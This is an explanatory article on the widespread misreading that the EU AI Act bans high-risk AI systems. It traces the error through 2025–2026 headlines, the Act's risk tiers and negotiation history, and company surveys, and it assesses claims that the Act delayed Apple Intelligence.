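Most of the clear examples of the claim date from early February 2025, when the first prohibitions in Article 5 started to apply. Several reports from those days have headlines announcing a ban on high-risk AI, but the articles describe the practices that Article 5 prohibits.

### Headlines from February 2025

*The EU is now enforcing the AI Act, banning high-risk AI systems* (2025), on the technology news site SiliconANGLE, covers social scoring, subliminal manipulation, emotion tracking and other practices on the Article 5 list. It correctly calls them "unacceptable" but never mentions the high-risk category after the headline. Readers would not learn that this category exists, or that it covers CV-ranking and credit-scoring systems.

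A day later, the legal news service Law360 published *'Far-Reaching' EU Ban On High-Risk AI Models Now In Effect* (2025). Its text also refers to "unacceptable risk". The word "models" in the headline is wrong too, because Article 5 bans practices, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Matt Worsfold of the law firm Ashurst used the phrase "far-reaching", but his remark follows a sentence about both the prohibitions and a new duty to train staff, so he may not have meant the bans alone.

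Other articles contradict their own headlines. *EU's AI Act's Ban on High-Risk AI Systems Now in Effect* (McKay, 2025) lists the Act's four risk levels and adds that obligations for high-risk systems will follow in 2026. *EU Bans High-Risk AI Systems as AI Act Comes Into Effect* (Gánem, 2025) explains that high-risk systems will face "heavy oversight" and that the ban covers only the risk level above them. Editors often write the headlines for other people's articles, which might explain some of these cases, but probably not McKay's, since he is the chief editor of the site that published his article.

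On two trade sites, ID Tech Wire's *EU AI Act Begins Initial Enforcement Phase, Banning High-Risk AI Systems* and TelecomLive's *EU's AI act takes effect* also have "high-risk" in the full headline but "unacceptable risk" in the text below. Mr Branding's blog post *EU Enforces AI Act, Bans High-Risk Systems, and Imposes Strict Compliance Rules* (2025) repeats its headline's error in the opening sentence, which announces a ban on systems that "pose high levels of risk or danger".

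Other coverage of the same event was accurate. Slashdot's *AI Systems With 'Unacceptable Risk' Are Now Banned In the EU* relayed a TechCrunch story with the correct term. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act's ban on Prohibited Practices takes effect* (2025) referred to prohibited practices. The European Commission's press release *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025) was also careful, referring to "a very limited number of prohibited AI use cases".

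An accurate article can still mislead someone who reads it quickly. The Star's *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* (2025) reports that the rules bar using AI to rank people's likelihood of defaulting on a loan, and only then adds that this applies when the ranking relies on unrelated personal data. Without that condition, the sentence describes ordinary credit scoring. An article on Finextra, a financial technology news site, lists the prohibitions correctly but also quotes a lawyer who says "these new rules" would reach foreign companies that use AI for recruitment in the EU. The lawyer was describing the reach of the whole Act, but readers could easily think the bans cover recruitment.

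### Company pages and examples from 2026

The software company Ibexa published *Did the EU just outlaw Skynet?*, a blog post whose subtitle mentions the Act's "ban on high-risk AI practices". The post goes through the original eight prohibitions and ends by calling them "high-risk applications". Yet its second paragraph gives a later date for the rules on high-risk systems in regulated products, so the post uses "high-risk" for both the prohibited practices and the systems those rules cover. The author wrote part of the post with a language model and corrected two of the model's factual errors. It is unclear whether the model or the author chose "high-risk".

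The mistake appears even in an article meant to correct myths about the Act. *Top 5 Myths About the EU AI Act*, from the Estonian compliance software company GDPR Register, rightly rejects the idea that the Act bans AI in general, but then states that "only a very narrow set of high-risk applications is banned". Under the next myth, it lists the pre-selection of job applicants and the automated grading of exams as high-risk uses. A recruiter who reads both passages might reasonably wonder whether CV screening is banned.

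The examples from 2026 are milder. *EU Agrees to Delay High-Risk AI Restrictions Amid Industry Pressure* (2026), from the identity verification company Sumsub, refers to "restrictions on the use of high-risk AI". That isn't false, since the duties restrict how companies sell and use these systems, but it leaves unclear whether the systems will be legal.

College Recruiter's *Under the EU AI Act, algorithmic scoring is legal* (2026) gets the main point right and quotes a security consultant who says "High-risk does not mean illegal." It then claims that virtually all employers and recruitment technology companies in the EU use these tools in ways that will become illegal by August 2027. The closest it comes to evidence is a consultant's remark that more than half of the recruitment companies his firm worked with this year lacked a documented system of human oversight. The date is also wrong,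 and another expert in the article gives December 2027.

### Why people mix up the two categories

None of these writers explains their wording, so its causes have to be inferred from the texts and the history of the law.

The simplest explanation for the misconception is the everyday meaning of "high-risk." Most people would call a practice high-risk if it is dangerous enough for the law to forbid it. Headlines saying that the EU banned high-risk AI are true in that sense, because the EU did ban some AI that carries high risks. But the Act gives "high-risk AI system" a legal definition, and most systems that meet it are legal. Readers go wrong when they see such a headline, later find CV sorting on an official list of high-risk uses, and conclude that the EU has banned CV sorting.

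Rewording other outlets' news can also introduce the false claim. *EU AI Act: High-Risk AI Systems Banned*, an unsigned article on a news site, appears to be a reworded version of TechCrunch's story, and its web address still contains TechCrunch's headline about "unacceptable risk". Replacing that phrase with "high-risk" would be harmless in most articles, but in the Act the two terms refer to different legal categories.

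The usual diagram of the Act adds to the confusion. The European Commission puts unacceptable risk directly above high risk in its list of four levels, which makes the banned uses look like the worst of the high-risk ones. For some uses this is close to the truth. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a crime-prediction system that doesn't meet all the conditions of the ban in Article 5 is still high-risk. But a CV ranker does not become a prohibited practice as it gets more biased or less accurate. SAIG, in a guide to Article 5, calls the mix-up "a common error" and uses credit scoring to explain the difference.

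Reports about deadlines also make it unclear which rules have taken effect. TelecomLive described the provisions that took effect in February 2025 as making AI systems safe and transparent, "especially those with high-risk applications", although the duties for high-risk systems were still years away. In 2026 the Digital Omnibus both postponed those duties and added a prohibition. The headline of *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release on its position, puts "delayed application" next to "ban on nudifier apps". The headline is accurate, but a hurried reader could think that Parliament had delayed a ban.

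Some confusion may date from the negotiations. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) compares the Commission's original proposal with the final Act. The proposal prohibited subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and some forms of social scoring and live biometric identification by police. Parliament's amendments added biometric categorisation, facial recognition databases, emotion recognition and predicting whether individuals will commit crimes. The Council only proposed changes to prohibitions already in the draft.

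The final deal kept Parliament's additions in narrower form. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note to the member states' representatives from 26 January 2024, explains that negotiators put several of the remaining biometric uses in Annex III. The technologies ended up on both sides of the line:

| Technology | Prohibited | High-risk |
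|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | At work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | In other settings |
| Biometric categorisation | To infer certain beliefs or characteristics | Some other sensitive categorisation |
| Remote biometric identification | Live, by police in public places, with exceptions | On recorded footage |

The compromise put extra conditions on police searches of recorded footage. Police must get authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours, and every search must be linked to a crime, a genuine threat or a missing person.

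People who followed the debate in 2023 may remember the wider bans Parliament wanted and assume they became law. This could explain some confusion about facial recognition, but not about hiring, lending or exams, which the Commission's first draft already listed as high-risk.

### What surveys tell us about understanding

Headlines don't show how many people believe the claim, and no survey of companies or the public seems to have included a question about whether the Act bans high-risk AI. In the available surveys, companies answered questions about related matters.

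The law firm Arthur Cox came closest when it asked professionals in Ireland who work in IT, data, risk, compliance, law and senior management how the Act defines their organisation. The firm's *Navigating the EU AI Act* reports that 61% answered deployer, 14% answered provider, and 25% were unsure. The firm suspects that more than 25% misunderstand their role, because a company that substantially alters a tool can become its provider. The Law Society of Ireland's *Many firms 'unclear on AI obligations'* (2025) reported the result as 25% of Irish companies being unclear about their obligations, although the question was only about their roles.

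Other surveys measure preparation or attitudes:

- Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reports a survey by the data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle. In it, 64% of companies had done little or nothing to implement the Act, although 73% saw a high or very high need to change their existing AI systems.
- In a Deloitte survey of German companies, which Tech Monitor covered, 52.3% expected the Act to constrain their ability to innovate.
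- Poland Insight's *EY: Companies in Poland Accelerate Adaptation to the AI Act* (2026) gives more recent figures. Over 70% of medium and large Polish companies were taking action to comply, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier, and 32% of companies called compliance a barrier to using AI.

None of these answers shows that a company believes high-risk systems are banned. A company that has done nothing may be confused, but it may also be busy or waiting for technical standards. And a company can understand the high-risk duties and still expect them to slow it down.

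There is better evidence that classification itself is hard. Nomtek's *The EU AI Act*, a software company's guide, cites a study by the German initiative appliedAI of 106 AI systems used in companies. The study classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not clearly classify the other 40%. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies in April 2026 and found that 74% had high-risk systems. The screening used only public information, and its result applies to AI companies in general only if those 50 are typical. Still, if the EU banned high-risk AI, 37 of them would have to change a product or take it off the EU market.

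### What believing it could lead to

There are few documented effects of the false claim. The closest example comes from Welly Mulia, the founder of a software company, who told College Recruiter that he watched a recruitment platform lose three large clients in one quarter after lawyers flagged its high-risk classification. Mulia doesn't name the platform or the clients, and the clients may have left to avoid the extra work rather than because they thought the tool was illegal.

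Large companies with their own lawyers seem to know that high-risk systems are not banned. Clancy reported that banks welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules, and extra time to comply is only useful for systems a bank expects to keep. The false claim is probably more likely to mislead small organisations. A school that reads about a ban on high-risk AI might drop exam-marking software it could lawfully use.

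The opposite mistake is at least as plausible. An employer that believes the EU has banned high-risk AI may see that its CV ranker is openly on sale, conclude that it can't be high-risk, and fail to prepare for the duties that start in December 2027. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who assessed about a dozen organisations describes teams that spent weeks debating whether they were providers or deployers, then stopped before classifying their systems. The consultant doesn't blame the false claim for this. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* reports advice that firms still need to list their AI systems and classify their uses despite the postponement.

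The misconception could also harm job applicants and borrowers. PwC's *Europäisches Parlament verabschiedet Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* mentions their rights to complain about AI systems and to get explanations of decisions based on high-risk ones. Someone who thinks high-risk systems are illegal may assume that no employer or bank uses them, and so never ask for an explanation. This harm is still hypothetical, because people probably can't use the right to an explanation yet.

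The costliest mistake for a company would be to overlook a real prohibition. A manager who thinks "high-risk" means "banned" and then reads that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules would naturally conclude that the bans have been delayed too. However, law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend the existing prohibitions. An employer that keeps using emotion recognition in job interviews until 2027 is already breaking the law and risks the higher of the Act's two main fines.

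Reassuring people too much can have the same effect. GDPR Register calls the prohibited uses "extreme edge cases – not everyday tools", but software that tracks the emotions of call centre staff could look like an ordinary management product to the company buying it.

Enforcement also started later than some reports suggested. SiliconANGLE wrote in February 2025 that regulators could now clamp down on offenders. According to the European Commission's 2026 report, the rules on enforcing the prohibitions did not apply until 2 August 2026, although companies had to obey the prohibitions in the meantime.

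The claim can also distort political arguments about the Act. Supporters who repeat it promise people more protection than the law gives. Campaigners who follow the law closely tend to avoid this. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) describes certain risky systems as "at least partially" prohibited. In December 2023, Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* quoted the group's complaint about the deal, which was that member states had left people without protection where they needed it most. That complaint would be hard to understand if the Act had banned all high-risk AI.

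### Did the Act delay Apple Intelligence?

Opponents can overstate the burden by blaming the Act for the effects of other laws. A February 2025 SiliconANGLE article quotes the analyst Holger Mueller as saying that the AI Act had already affected Apple, "which has delayed the rollout of Apple Intelligence in Europe". Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for writing, images and the assistant Siri.

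Apple instead blamed "regulatory uncertainties brought about by the Digital Markets Act", the EU's competition law for very large technology platforms, in a June 2024 statement quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Features Not Coming to European Union at Launch* (2024). DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported the same explanation. SiliconANGLE itself had named another law at the time, the Digital Services Act, in *Apple delays release of Apple Intelligence, two other new features* (2024).

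Apple was concerned about interoperability, the duty to let competitors' products work with its own. The pattern of the delay fits that explanation. *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* (Meyer, 2024) reported that the small share of Apple's EU users with Macs would get the features after all. The EU has applied the strictest duties of the Digital Markets Act to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems but not to the Mac's, whereas the AI Act has no exemption for laptops.

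The same thing happened again when Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that EU users would get the new Siri on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple has an interest in making the Digital Markets Act look bad, and its account of its talks with regulators is one-sided. Apple accuses the regulators of an "extreme interpretation" of that law and says they rejected an 18-month plan to gradually open its features to other assistants. But Apple didn't mention the AI Act in its complaint, though a company looking for EU rules to criticise could easily have added it.
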